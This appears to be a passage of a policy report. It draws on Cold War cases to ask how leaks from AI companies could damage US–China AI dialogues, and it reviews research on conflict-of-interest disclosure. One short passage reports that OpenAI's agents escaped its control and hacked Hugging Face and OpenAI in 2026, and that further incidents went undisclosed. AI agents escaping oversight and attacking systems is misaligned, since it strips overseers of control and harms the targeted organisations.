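In the early Cold War, the Soviet bloc secretly organised and funded international associations of students, scientists and others. The CIA responded by funding groups that could compete with them. One was the US National Student Association, which sent young Americans to meetings abroad. Another was the Congress for Cultural Freedom, a Paris-based network of anti-communist intellectuals with magazines in several countries.

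The money usually went through foundations, some of which existed only on paper. New Statesman (1999) recounts that the CIA funded the London magazine Encounter through a dummy foundation, while the British government contributed smaller sums in brown envelopes and in cheques signed by wealthy friends. Michael Josselson, who ran the Congress for Cultural Freedom, was a CIA agent. Some of the student association's leaders also knew where the money came from, but most members did not.

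In February 1967 the magazine Ramparts exposed the CIA's payments to the student association. A former staff member had provided the tip, and reporters worked out which foundations had supplied the money. Dozens of reporters then traced the foundations' payments to other groups, and within a week they had exposed CIA support for dozens of organisations, according to a once-secret CIA history. Sharing a funder was enough to bring these groups down together, even though they often had little else in common.

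Many people who hadn't known about the CIA money felt used. "The few who knew prostituted us all," complained Robert Beyers, the student association's public relations director in the 1950s. Left-wing activists had won some arguments inside the association and taken this as evidence of open debate. Two of them, Todd Gitlin and Bob Ross, now concluded that the CIA had tolerated them to make the association look independent. A conservative student group attacked the claim that the money had supported only foreign work, arguing that a subsidy for one part of an organisation helps all of it.

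At Encounter, the editor Stephen Spender resigned and Melvin Lasky stayed. According to Prospect's *Cultural capital* (2022), the critic Frank Kermode, a co-editor, also left, but the magazine lasted until 1991. The Wire's *CIA Sponsored Indian Magazines Engaged India's Best Writers* reports that Gabriel García Márquez, who had written for one of the magazines aimed at Latin America, told its editor privately that he felt like a "cuckold" and would not write for it again.

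The Congress for Cultural Freedom fared worse than its members after its CIA funding became public. The CIA had arranged what it called an amicable separation in 1966, according to CIA's *Origins of the Congress for Cultural Freedom, 1949-1950*. Ending the funding a year before the exposure did not save the organisation. Josselson resigned in 1967, and the Congress slowly fell apart. According to the CIA's internal history, no prominent member suffered much real harm. The CIA was hardly neutral, but Spender, Raymond Aron and others did keep their reputations. Less famous people may have found it harder to recover, and the history contains little about them.

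In India, the exposure also hurt people who had never taken CIA money. *Quiet Americans in India* recounts that the American ambassador, Chester Bowles, complained it would damage America's extensive ties with Indian universities and scholars that had nothing to do with intelligence. The Indian government announced an official inquiry. A book published in Bombay in 1952 had already accused the CIA of bribing Indian journalists and politicians, but it had attracted little attention. After 1967 such accusations became common, and they came up repeatedly in talks between Indian and American diplomats into the late 1980s.

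But Ramparts was only one cause of the 20 years of suspicion. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi already distrusted the CIA, and India resented its dependence on American food aid. The Soviet KGB leaked forged American documents to Indian newspapers to keep the story going. Some of the suspicion was justified. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a later US ambassador, confirmed that the CIA had twice given money to Gandhi's own party to keep communists out of power in Indian states.

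The exposure also affected a secret British programme in India, where officials were paying local contacts to spread anti-communist material. The officials feared that the search for the CIA would uncover them too, so they stopped approaching new contacts and suspended meetings with existing ones.

President Johnson appointed a three-man committee to review the funding, led by Nicholas Katzenbach, a senior State Department official, and including the CIA's director, Richard Helms. The committee's report, which appears with *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Cater) to President Johnson*, recommended that no federal agency give covert support to any American educational or private voluntary organisation. The committee wanted to remove foreign doubts about the independence of all such organisations, including the great majority that had never taken secret money. Johnson accepted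 the policy in March, six weeks after appointing the committee, and set a deadline of 31 December for ending existing support.

A footnote allowed exceptions for overriding reasons of national security, with the approval of the secretaries of state and defense, but never for an educational, philanthropic or cultural body. Officials reviewed about 34 major projects. Most received "surge funding", a final payment to cover a year or so while they looked for other donors, according to *Memorandum From the Secretary of the 303 Committee (Jessup)*. The 303 Committee, which oversaw covert operations, moved a few projects abroad and decided that some others fell outside the ban. Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, which broadcast to the Soviet bloc, continued. Jessup maintained that the relocated projects followed both the spirit and the wording of the policy, but foreign students who had just learned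 about the payments might have disagreed.

Katzenbach's committee also wanted a public body to fund such work openly. The government banned most of the secret funding in less than a year, but setting up an open replacement took 16 years. A second committee debated the idea without much result, and Congress created no such body until the National Endowment for Democracy in 1983.

### Pugwash and Cyrus Eaton

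The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain met to discuss nuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, a wealthy industrialist who favoured better relations with the Soviet Union, invited them and provided much of the early funding. According to Guest and colleagues, his money seems to have reduced the conferences' credibility in the United States because many Americans regarded him as biased towards communism.

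People knew this about Eaton without a leaked document. Some people suspected that his sympathies, or the Soviet participants' links to their government, had made the meetings a tool of Moscow. Several scientists lost influence by taking part, and the Johnson administration avoided dealing with Pugwash because it feared opponents would accuse it of consorting with communist stooges. Others stayed away because they found Pugwash too anti-communist.

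The conferences nevertheless continued, and historians credit them with contributing to the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 and the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. How much they contributed is hard to establish, since governments negotiated both treaties and had their own reasons to want them. But the ideas still reached later negotiators, even though an administration had kept its distance in public.

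Pugwash may have survived for several reasons. The participants thought of themselves as scientists first, and although national loyalties never disappeared, this seems to have preserved enough goodwill to get them through the worst periods. The busy social programme helped them get to know one another, and confidentiality let them speak freely. They could also judge a technical argument, such as one about detecting underground explosions, regardless of who had funded the meeting. Perhaps most importantly, American and Soviet weapons experts had few other places to meet.

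### Why some channels recovered

| Case | Closeness of the tie | Did participants know? | Was there a substitute? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Agents and equipment inside the inspection teams | UNSCOM's leaders knew of one operation but not the larger one | No; the UN had to create one | New body within a year; no inspections for almost four |
| Pakistan | The CIA was behind the campaign itself | Afridi did, but his health workers did not | Parents could refuse, or use informal medicine | Vaccination fell most in Islamist districts, then partly recovered |
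| CIA funding | Secret grants, plus an agent running one organisation | A few leaders did; most members did not | Other magazines and donors, though not for every group | Mixed; the Congress declined but Encounter lasted until 1991 |
| Pugwash | Open funding from a politically controversial donor | Yes | Few other East–West meetings of scientists | Survived, with less influence in Washington |

Close ties to a hidden operation did the most harm to the organisations that had them. UNSCOM never returned to Iraq, and the Congress for Cultural Freedom did not last long after the CIA agent who ran it left. Closeness predicts much less well who else was harmed. The vaccinators in Pakistan and the American scholars in India had no tie to the hidden operations, but to outsiders they looked like the people who did.

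Being unaware of the hidden agenda helped some individuals, especially famous ones who could resign publicly and had other work to be judged by. It did little for the organisations and nothing for the vaccinators, because the people attacking them did not care who had been deceived.

The cases also give some support to the idea that a channel lasts when nobody can replace it. The Security Council still wanted inspections, so it rebuilt them under another name, and Pugwash's participants kept coming, while García Márquez stopped writing for one magazine. Four cases can't establish this, especially famous ones, because few people would have written about an exposure that did no damage.

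In Iraq, Pakistan and India, someone also had a reason to keep publicizing what had been exposed. Saddam's government used the spying charge against inspectors it already wanted gone, the Taliban used the Afridi case against vaccines, and the KGB added forgeries to the real revelations. If a genuine memo leaked from an AI company, officials in Washington or Beijing who had always opposed the dialogues could use it the same way.

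### How a company's AI plan would differ

Iraq had a legal duty to admit inspectors, but a Chinese expert can leave an unofficial dialogue at any time, so suspicion could end the dialogue faster. If a company had acted alone, though, Washington could condemn the plan and investigate the company's leaders. It could hardly do that when its own agencies were responsible, as they were for the eavesdropping and the secret funding of private groups. The CIA's funding followed policies that the National Security Council had approved in 1951.

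Participants in a dialogue also know far more than a parent in rural Pakistan. They have met one another and could read the leaked memo themselves instead of hearing about it from a preacher. But the Pakistani ruse was aimed at one man, and the CIA's grants were meant to win arguments. A plan to disable Chinese data centres would threaten the Chinese participants' own country, and they might not care much that their American colleagues had also been deceived.

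The main difference in the Pugwash case is that participants could consider Eaton's views before accepting the invitation, whereas exposing a hidden plan would change how people understood meetings that had already taken place. The conferences are therefore better evidence of how a controversial donor affects a dialogue than of how a leak would.

In Iraq and Pakistan, the spies worked through the channel itself. The company in the invented memo might never have used the dialogues at all. If investigators found that its planners had drawn on staff reports from the meetings, Iraq would be the closest parallel, and the other side would have good reason to want different people and new rules. If the company had only given the convenor a grant, the case would be more like 1967, when a shared funder was enough to discredit groups that had little else in common.

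## Have exposures of AI companies damaged dialogue so far?

Nobody has reported that a leak from an AI company ended a US–China dialogue or caused a participant to leave one. The closest thing to a test came in April 2026, when The New Yorker reported that OpenAI's leaders had once discussed making world powers, including China and Russia, bid against each other for its technology. The next month, Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing, and China confirmed a new official dialogue. This is mildly reassuring, but the plan was old, nobody had carried it out, and it would have offered China something it might have wanted to buy.

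### The "countries plan"

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's investigation was mainly about whether people could trust Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). A small part of it covered a plan to pit countries against one another. In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy adviser at OpenAI, suggested ways to avoid an international AI arms race. Greg Brockman, now the company's president, reportedly proposed roughly the opposite, that OpenAI could make money by playing governments off against one another, perhaps through a bidding war, as PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders* recounts.

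Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now head of policy at Anthropic, called the plan a prisoner's dilemma. Each government might prefer that nobody paid, but one that refused would risk leaving the technology to a rival that paid. Clark said this made it "kind of dangerous" not to fund OpenAI.

Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* reports that Hedley objected that the company was discussing selling Vladimir Putin what might be the most destructive technology ever invented. The New Yorker reviewed documents from the time and found that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting. OpenAI called this account "ridiculous" and said people had only exchanged high-level ideas about encouraging countries to cooperate.

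In September 2026, The Atlantic published a second account by Kevin Roose, who had interviewed more than 150 people for a book. According to Long Yue's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* ("A split that changed the AI landscape"), five people told Roose that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, had devised an auction of rights to the company's future AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The two men expected governments to take the technology from private companies eventually, so they thought OpenAI might as well sell it and use the money.

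In December 2017, Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, emailed Brockman, Sutskever and other executives to warn that the plan would worsen the arms race, could contribute to human rights atrocities and would damage OpenAI's moral legitimacy. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

OpenAI and its former employees may partly be describing different stages of the same idea. UDN's *AI技術險賣給中俄！OpenAI黑歷史曝光 阿莫戴出走催生Anthropic* ("AI technology nearly sold to China and Russia!") reports that the idea began as an international alliance to share AGI's benefits and manage its risks, and only later became an auction. That would explain why OpenAI remembers a proposal for cooperation, but it would not be a reason to dismiss Amodei's email, which objected to selling.

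The two investigations also differ on how the plan ended. The New Yorker reports that OpenAI dropped it because employees talked about quitting, while The Atlantic reports that OpenAI shelved it when Microsoft provided money. Both could be true. Microsoft first invested in 2019, so the staff may have stopped the plan well before the company found another way to pay for its research.

The story was also not entirely new in 2026. Al-Sibai reported in *Former OpenAI Employee Says Company Had Plan to Start AGI Bidding War* that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had described a planned bidding war between the American, Chinese and Russian governments on a 2024 podcast. Aschenbrenner had heard about it from several people. A Chinese expert who followed the American AI industry closely could therefore have known the outline for two years.

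### How people in China reacted

No Chinese ministry, state newspaper or scholar seems to have responded publicly to the countries plan. Chinese technology and financial media covered The Atlantic's account, but mostly as the story of a feud between OpenAI and Anthropic. QbitAI's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), roughly "So much gossip! I loved the inside story of Altman and Dario's falling-out", names China as one of the intended bidders with no apparent offense.

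The most pointed remark in that part of QbitAI's article is about Amodei. After explaining that he worried about how countries with different political systems would use AGI, the article adds in brackets that readers probably all know where he stands. So even in a story about OpenAI's secret, the writer expected readers to know Amodei's public attitude to China. This is one writer's aside on a technology site, and officials may see things differently.

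The Taiwanese headline and the headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Reportedly Considered Deals With China and Russia and Courted Kanye West* (2026) both made it sound alarming that China might have bought the technology. A reader in Beijing might think OpenAI had been cynical, but the plan would at least have let China bid.

There is also no public sign that convenors changed their guest lists, but this is very weak evidence that they didn't, because outsiders rarely know who attends. Even the company staff at the 2023 Geneva talks were never named. If a Chinese institute had privately asked a convenor not to invite anyone from OpenAI in 2026, the public would probably not have found out.

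The official delegations are slightly better evidence. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia travelled with Trump to the May summit, according to The Atlantic's *AI Has Broken Containment*. Beijing was evidently willing to receive the head of an American developer a month after the New Yorker article. But Musk is one of Altman's best-known opponents, so the visit doesn't show how Beijing would have treated someone from OpenAI.

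OpenAI itself kept promoting cooperation. Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenAI exec is 'cautiously optimistic' about the US working with China* that, during the week of the first official session in September, one of the company's executives was "cautiously optimistic" about the United States working with China and called communication a starting place.

### Why this is a weak test

The countries plan was nine years old when The New Yorker described it. By then, two of the people who had objected to it, Amodei and Clark, were leading a competitor. The plan was also only meant to raise money, so a Chinese participant could dislike it without feeling less safe.

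Employees also acted rather well in this case. A junior researcher was in a meeting where the leaders discussed the plan, so knowledge of it was not limited to the inner circle. But employees who knew about it opposed it and may have stopped it. If the same thing came out about the company in the invented memo, the professor in Beijing would have to ask whether her American colleagues had known of the plan and, if so, what they had done about it. She might still wonder why nobody had warned her.

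Other pressures in 2026 strongly favoured talks, mainly AI models' growing ability to find security flaws and the trade negotiations already under way. Even if the New Yorker article made some Chinese officials more suspicious, these pressures could easily have outweighed that suspicion.

Some invented numbers show how little the absence of damage should change anyone's mind. Suppose a reader begins by thinking it equally likely that exposures spread distrust strongly or hardly at all. For an old, abandoned commercial plan, the reader expects visible damage to the talks 15% of the time if the effect is strong and 5% if it is weak. Seeing no damage then lowers the probability of a strong effect from 50% to about 47%:

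(0.5 × 0.85) ÷ (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.47

A leaked plan to attack Chinese data centres would be a much better test than the exposures so far. If a reader expected visible damage 80% of the time with a strong effect and 20% of the time with a weak one, seeing no damage would lower the probability of a strong effect from 50% to 20%.

### Two more recent leaks

The New Yorker's story was about 2017, but OpenAI has also faced a more recent accusation of secrecy. In July 2026, its agents escaped its control and hacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. The attack was larger and more severe than first reported, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). By September, independent researchers had found further incidents that they said OpenAI had known about but not disclosed.

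Less than two weeks later, American and Chinese officials agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The revelations may well have helped, since rogue agents are a problem for both governments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, thought the Hugging Face attack had made it more viable for American companies to agree to slow down. It is harder to tell whether the attack also made agreements between governments more viable, because the trade talks had their own timetable.

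OpenAI's silence about the incidents might have left Chinese experts less trusting of its staff but more eager to talk. The experts could respond to an accident by asking for faster warnings, but if a company had meant to attack Chinese data centres, they would have little reason to trust its promise to provide them.

The subject of another leak, in October, was much closer to a pivotal act. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told employees about three proposals for how the industry might develop AI safely. One was an international inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Another, the "Demis plan", named after Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, would bring the leading labs together in one international organisation that supplied models to member countries.

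Altman called the third endgame the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky. In it, one developer builds AI that can improve itself, becomes overwhelmingly rich and uses its power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). Altman told the staff that this plan was obviously terrible, though he reportedly also said that OpenAI couldn't risk falling behind its competitors.

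According to the Russian edition of the business magazine Inc., Altman included the scenario for completeness, and some employees took it as a dig at Anthropic. The article also says the inspectorate would need the cooperation of countries building advanced models, including China. A fair reader could hardly see this as a secret plan against China. Trump and Xi met again a month later, and nobody has reported that the leak came up.

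But the coverage shows how a leak could be misread. Right after describing the third scenario, The News International wrote that Altman "favors this path". The rest of the sentence makes clear that the path is international oversight. A hurried translator could still make it read as an admission that OpenAI wanted to destroy everyone else's chips, and an official looking for a reason to stop the talks might not check the original.

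### What the companies say openly about China

Chinese officials distrusted American proposals before any of these articles appeared. They could understandably see the "trap" that Jake Sullivan described. If American companies are ahead and both countries agree to stop at their present level, the American lead becomes permanent. Inspectors checking that both sides have stopped may also learn a good deal about Chinese data centres.

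Chinese state media have also accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a technology blockade. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Still, the two governments found some agreement in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Anthropic publicly supports the chip restrictions. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei argued that very powerful AI would need millions of chips. He wrote that the United States and its allies might take a commanding and lasting lead if China couldn't get them, because AI systems could help build better AI systems. He feared that with enough chips, China would put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI. He said he did not regard DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries, but worried about what an authoritarian government could do with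 AI.

In September 2025 Anthropic also stopped selling its services to companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they are based. It said Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. In May 2026, the month of the Beijing summit, Anthropic published a paper on the rivalry between the United States and China.

Four months later Amodei called for slower AI development and international cooperation. His positions are compatible, because a country with a larger lead can slow down more and still stay ahead. But in Beijing they could look like a single strategy, in which China first loses access to chips and is then invited to discuss restraint. Amodei also said that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. That should reassure a sceptic somewhat, since someone setting a trap would normally ask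 the other side to go first.

OpenAI has used similar language about China for somewhat different purposes. In a paper on infrastructure, OpenAI (2025) warned that "Communist Party-led China" was expanding its electricity supply at unmatched speed while the United States fell behind. The company has a commercial interest in this argument because its data centres need enormous amounts of power, though the comparison may still be accurate.

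OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the company's ban on two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI said its aim was to build "democratic AI" and stop authoritarian governments from covertly interfering in democratic societies. If the attribution is right, exposing the accounts was reasonable. The exposure also gives Americans a reason to wonder whether a Chinese argument about AI safety is sincere, so this kind of distrust can affect Chinese participants too.

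Even OpenAI's proposals for cooperation can sound one-sided. In September 2026 it asked the US government to lead work on global standards for advanced AI, through the American safety institute and with other countries. In *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026), Gizmodo asked whether China would trust the United States with that role. OpenAI might reply that the American institute already tests the most capable models, which is a good reason to involve the institute but a weaker reason to put the US government in charge.

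A more cynical explanation is that warning about China helps AI companies lobby for subsidies and against regulation. NonZero Newsletter's *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT* suggests this, but concedes that it is only a hypothesis. The New Yorker investigation offers some support in Altman's case. According to Landymore, from 2017 Altman repeatedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When they asked for his source, he said he had heard things. One official who looked into the claim concluded that it was a sales pitch.

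This episode may matter more for dialogue than the countries plan. American experts who suspect China of running a secret AGI programme are less likely to believe a Chinese participant who denies it. Nobody has shown that Altman's claims caused such suspicions, and at least one official was not persuaded by them. Altman's claims also don't show that Amodei's reasons for supporting export controls are insincere.

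### Has open advocacy done more harm than secrets?

Exposures of AI companies probably haven't damaged dialogue so far, mainly because the secrets exposed seem to have had so little effect. A company that supports export controls argues for them repeatedly, and the controls stop Chinese developers from buying some chips. The countries plan never harmed those developers.

The clearest individual case is Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025. On his personal website, he attributed about 40% of the decision to his strong disagreement with Anthropic's anti-China statements, and added that he thought most people at Anthropic would disagree with them too. He was an employee, not a dialogue participant, but he moved to another American developer, so for him at least, the company's public position mattered more than its nationality.

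It is much harder to show that such statements have damaged a dialogue. The US government introduced the chip restrictions for its own reasons, before most people had heard of Anthropic, and Chinese diplomats direct their complaints mainly at that government. The diplomats would still have had most of the same objections in 2024 if every American developer had stayed silent. The companies' share of the blame depends on how much their lobbying has strengthened or prolonged the restrictions, which outsiders can't easily measure.

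The official talks resumed despite both the New Yorker article and Anthropic's public positions. If that is weak evidence that the secret did no harm, the same is true of the advocacy. Unofficial dialogues might be more easily harmed, because an invitation to meet Anthropic's staff is easier to decline than a summit.

Open advocacy has one advantage for a dialogue. A Chinese expert who meets someone from Anthropic already knows that the company wants to restrict China's access to chips, and can decide beforehand whether the conversation is worthwhile. Scientists could likewise consider Cyrus Eaton's politics before deciding whether to go to Pugwash. But if a plan to shut down Chinese data centres later leaked from a company that had campaigned for export controls, the expert would probably find the plan easier to believe because of the company's earlier statements.

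## Does disclosing ties protect a channel?

A Chinese expert can read a developer's views on export controls on its website, but she may have no way to learn that an American academic in the dialogue owns shares in the company. Disclosure means telling her about the shares while letting the academic keep them and stay in the dialogue. It is easy to do, but it can't reveal a hidden plan, and in some experiments people gave worse advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Disclosure would probably help a dialogue most after a leak, when people would want to know who had ties to the company.

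### Whom to tell

Fellow participants need to know about ties before they start talking. If the professor in Beijing knows that a colleague works for a developer, she can take this into account when he calls data centre inspections impractical. She can also be more careful about what she tells him.

Governments usually find out who attends these dialogues. Guest and colleagues thought that organisers couldn't hide participants' names from governments and shouldn't try. But a ministry that knows the names may still not know that a participant once worked for an AI developer or received a grant from one. An official who approved a professor's travel would much rather learn of such ties from a briefing beforehand than from a newspaper after a leak.

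Deciding whether to tell the public is harder. Guest and colleagues saw two advantages in keeping the attendee list private. Participants run less political risk, so more may come, and outsiders can't hold one controversial participant against the others or the ideas they discussed. But participants can't gain credibility for working on safety if the public doesn't know they attended. Paul Berg, who organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of genetic engineering, invited journalists. He thought this kept the public from seeing it as a secretive meeting of scientists whose conclusions everyone else had to live with. Guest and colleagues suspected that the reasons for confidentiality are usually stronger.

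But a private list might not stay private. After a leak at a developer, reporters would look for anyone who had met Chinese experts privately, and an ordinary meeting would look worse because the organisers had concealed it. If organisers publish only some of the names, Guest and colleagues advise them to say so.

Facilitators, who chair discussions and help when participants talk past each other, also have something to disclose. Drawing on handbooks for unofficial diplomacy, Guest and colleagues advised them to be open about why they took the role, because participants lose trust if they later discover a different motive. The researchers were unsure how well this applied to AI, since the handbooks mainly concern violent conflicts. It probably does apply, given how angry the FrontierMath contributors were to learn of OpenAI's role only after doing the work. A facilitator who hopes the meeting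 will call for slower AI development can still treat both sides fairly, but should tell them about that hope at the start.

### What a declaration should contain

Listing a person's name and one employer isn't enough, as Zico Kolter's entry on the Singapore list showed. Medical journals ask authors for much more. More than 5,400 of them use a standard form, according to *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019). On it, authors report who paid for or helped with the work, including travel and free equipment. They also report any financial relationship in the past 36 months that might appear to have influenced them, such as a job, board seat, consulting fee, grant, patent or shareholding.

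A 36-month disclosure period is too short for AI dialogues. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, so a form he filled in today would not include that job. The medical questions also don't cover confidentiality agreements. A participant who has signed one may have to stay silent after a leak, and others should know this in advance, even if they can't know the agreement's details.

Here is what an invented academic might declare, whose name badge shows only a university:

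| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Employer | University professor since 2022 |
| Former employer | Research scientist at the developer, 2018–2022 |
| Shares | Owns shares in the developer, worth more than a year's salary |
| Grants | $200,000 from the developer for a student's research, 2025–2027 |
| Advisory roles | Unpaid adviser to the developer's safety team since March 2026 |
| Confidentiality | Agreement with the developer about unreleased models, with no end date |
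| Last updated | November 2026 |

Participants would need to update the form before each meeting, because people change jobs and accept grants in the meantime. Some may not want to reveal exactly how much their shares are worth, but a rough range is probably enough, since the professor mainly needs to know whether the person would lose a little money or a fortune if the company collapsed.

### Advisers who disclose a conflict

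The best-known evidence against disclosure comes from a guessing game in which people with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they disclosed it (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*). The full design and figures are in Cain's dissertation of the same title.

The experimenters assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers closely examined six jars of coins, worth $18.16 on average, and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. They earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Only some of the estimators whose advisers earned more for high guesses saw a note, in large bold type, explaining how the adviser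 earned money.

| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own best guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators allowed for some of it but not enough, and their guesses became less accurate. Cain suggests that advisers may have expected estimators to discount their advice and raised the figure to compensate, and that they may also have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

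A problem with the experiment is that the students tended to underestimate the jars, so an exaggerated suggestion could accidentally be closer to the truth. In a second experiment in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, 261 people advised on or estimated the prices of four houses near the university, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, compared with $236,000 from those with an undisclosed conflict and $255,000 from those who disclosed it. Sunita Sah, who studies conflicts of interest, later repeated the house-price experiment. Her advisers also became more biased after disclosure, but there was little or no effect on the people they advised.

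Other experiments found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, when the people they advised could punish them, or when advisers had a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In one, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and the people they advised could later see that the advice had fallen outside it. In real life, a doctor who prescribes too many opioids may sincerely believe that the patient needs them. Cain and Banker are partly defending Cain's earlier work, but their point about sincere bias is good. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again, this time with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can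 make bias worse, and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

Disclosure seems more useful when people can avoid the conflict. Medical Xpress (2014) reports experiments by Sah and George Loewenstein in which advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to reject it so they could declare that they had none. An academic might likewise refuse a small consulting fee from a developer to have nothing to disclose, but few people would give up a job or a large grant for this reason.

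### People who hear about a conflict

Disclosure can also make people distrust sound work. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) sent 503 American internists summaries of trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. Each doctor read three summaries, which varied in the rigour of the trial and in whether they named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health or nobody as the funder. The odds that a doctor would be willing to prescribe the drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as when it named the government. The doctors noticed differences in rigour, but marked down company-funded trials even when they were rigorous.

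Some of this discounting may be sensible. The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures* points out that companies have sometimes withheld unfavourable data, which a reader can't detect from a summary, although nobody knows how large the right discount is. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) acknowledges that the doctors knew the trials were invented and the study was about funding. They may have answered as they thought a careful doctor should.

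Two other studies of doctors found less effect from disclosure. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, disclosed industry funding made no difference to how Dutch psychiatrists judged an invented drug trial. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a three-arm trial with general practitioners, found no evidence of a large effect on their confidence in the conclusions. But in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, 50 hospital clinicians rated an antidepressant study as much less credible when they learned that its presenter had several conflicts of interest and had used a ghostwriter. The clinicians didn't separate the presenter's honesty from the quality of the data. This could be a warning for AI safety dialogues, though ghostwriting is closer to misconduct than to an ordinary tie.

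In the most realistic test, which used real decisions, John and colleagues randomly gave some reviewers at a medical journal the authors' conflict declarations and withheld them from others. The test included 838 reviewers and 1,480 papers, and the comparison used papers with at least one reviewer from each group. Reviewers who received the declarations gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, compared with 2.70 from the others. For papers with a declared conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85. Neither difference was statistically significant. The reviewers considered conflicts important and believed they could correct for them. UCSF's *Conflict of Interest Statements Don’t Affect Peer Review* (2019) suggests that the reviewers did not adjust their scores because they had no clear guidance on how a conflict should affect a review.

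People sometimes follow advice more after the adviser discloses a conflict of interest, even though they trust the advice less. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes an experiment on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut. A man offered more than 250 passengers a choice of $5 or a lottery ticket, worth less on average, for completing a survey. Without a recommendation, 8% chose the lottery. This rose to 20% when he recommended it, and to 42% when he added that he would get a bonus if they took it. Passengers didn't want to deprive him of the bonus or imply that he was biased.

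In another of Sah's experiments, the share of people who followed clearly bad advice fell from 84% to 52% when they learned of the conflict from someone other than the adviser. In a further experiment, the share fell from 88% to 50% when people could change their minds after the adviser had left. In *Insinuation Anxiety* (2019), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people worried about signalling distrust whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, but worried less when it came from an outside source.

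A disclosure can also make someone seem more expert. Sah showed about 450 men videos in which an actor playing a surgeon explained two treatments for prostate cancer. When the surgeon admitted a bias towards surgery because surgeons know more about it, 74% of the men chose surgery, compared with 65% without this disclosure.

### Which findings apply to a dialogue?

The exaggeration in the coin-jar experiment would probably be weaker at a dialogue, because a developer's employee doesn't earn a bonus each time a Chinese expert believes him. He might still want the other side to think his company's safeguards work well, and argue harder because he expects them to discount what he says. His listeners are experts who can challenge him and will meet him again, which helps with claims they can check. But if he says inspectors could never verify a pause in training, it may be years before anyone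 finds out whether he was wrong.

The ferry passengers were strangers making a small choice in front of the man who would benefit. Social pressure could be stronger at a dialogue, where participants want to remain on good terms and may be speaking through an interpreter. But they rarely have to decide anything on the spot. Sah's results suggest that the convenor, not the employee, should tell people about the tie, preferably in writing before the meeting. The professor should also have time to discuss any proposal with colleagues after the employee has left.

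The studies of doctors disagree, so it is harder to predict whether experts would discount a good argument because a developer's employee made it. The journal reviewers are probably the closest match to dialogue participants, since they were specialists judging detailed technical work. If participants behaved the same way, disclosure wouldn't stop them listening to company staff, but it might not make them more careful. A convenor could improve on the journal's practice by explaining how to use the information. For instance, participants might ask for independent evidence whenever a speaker makes a claim about a company that employs or pays the speaker.

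These experiments mostly measured whether disclosure changed advice, or what people thought of it, at the time. None tested what happens when people already know about a tie and then learn that the company hid something terrible. Disclosure could still help participants after a leak, even if it did not improve the quality of discussion.

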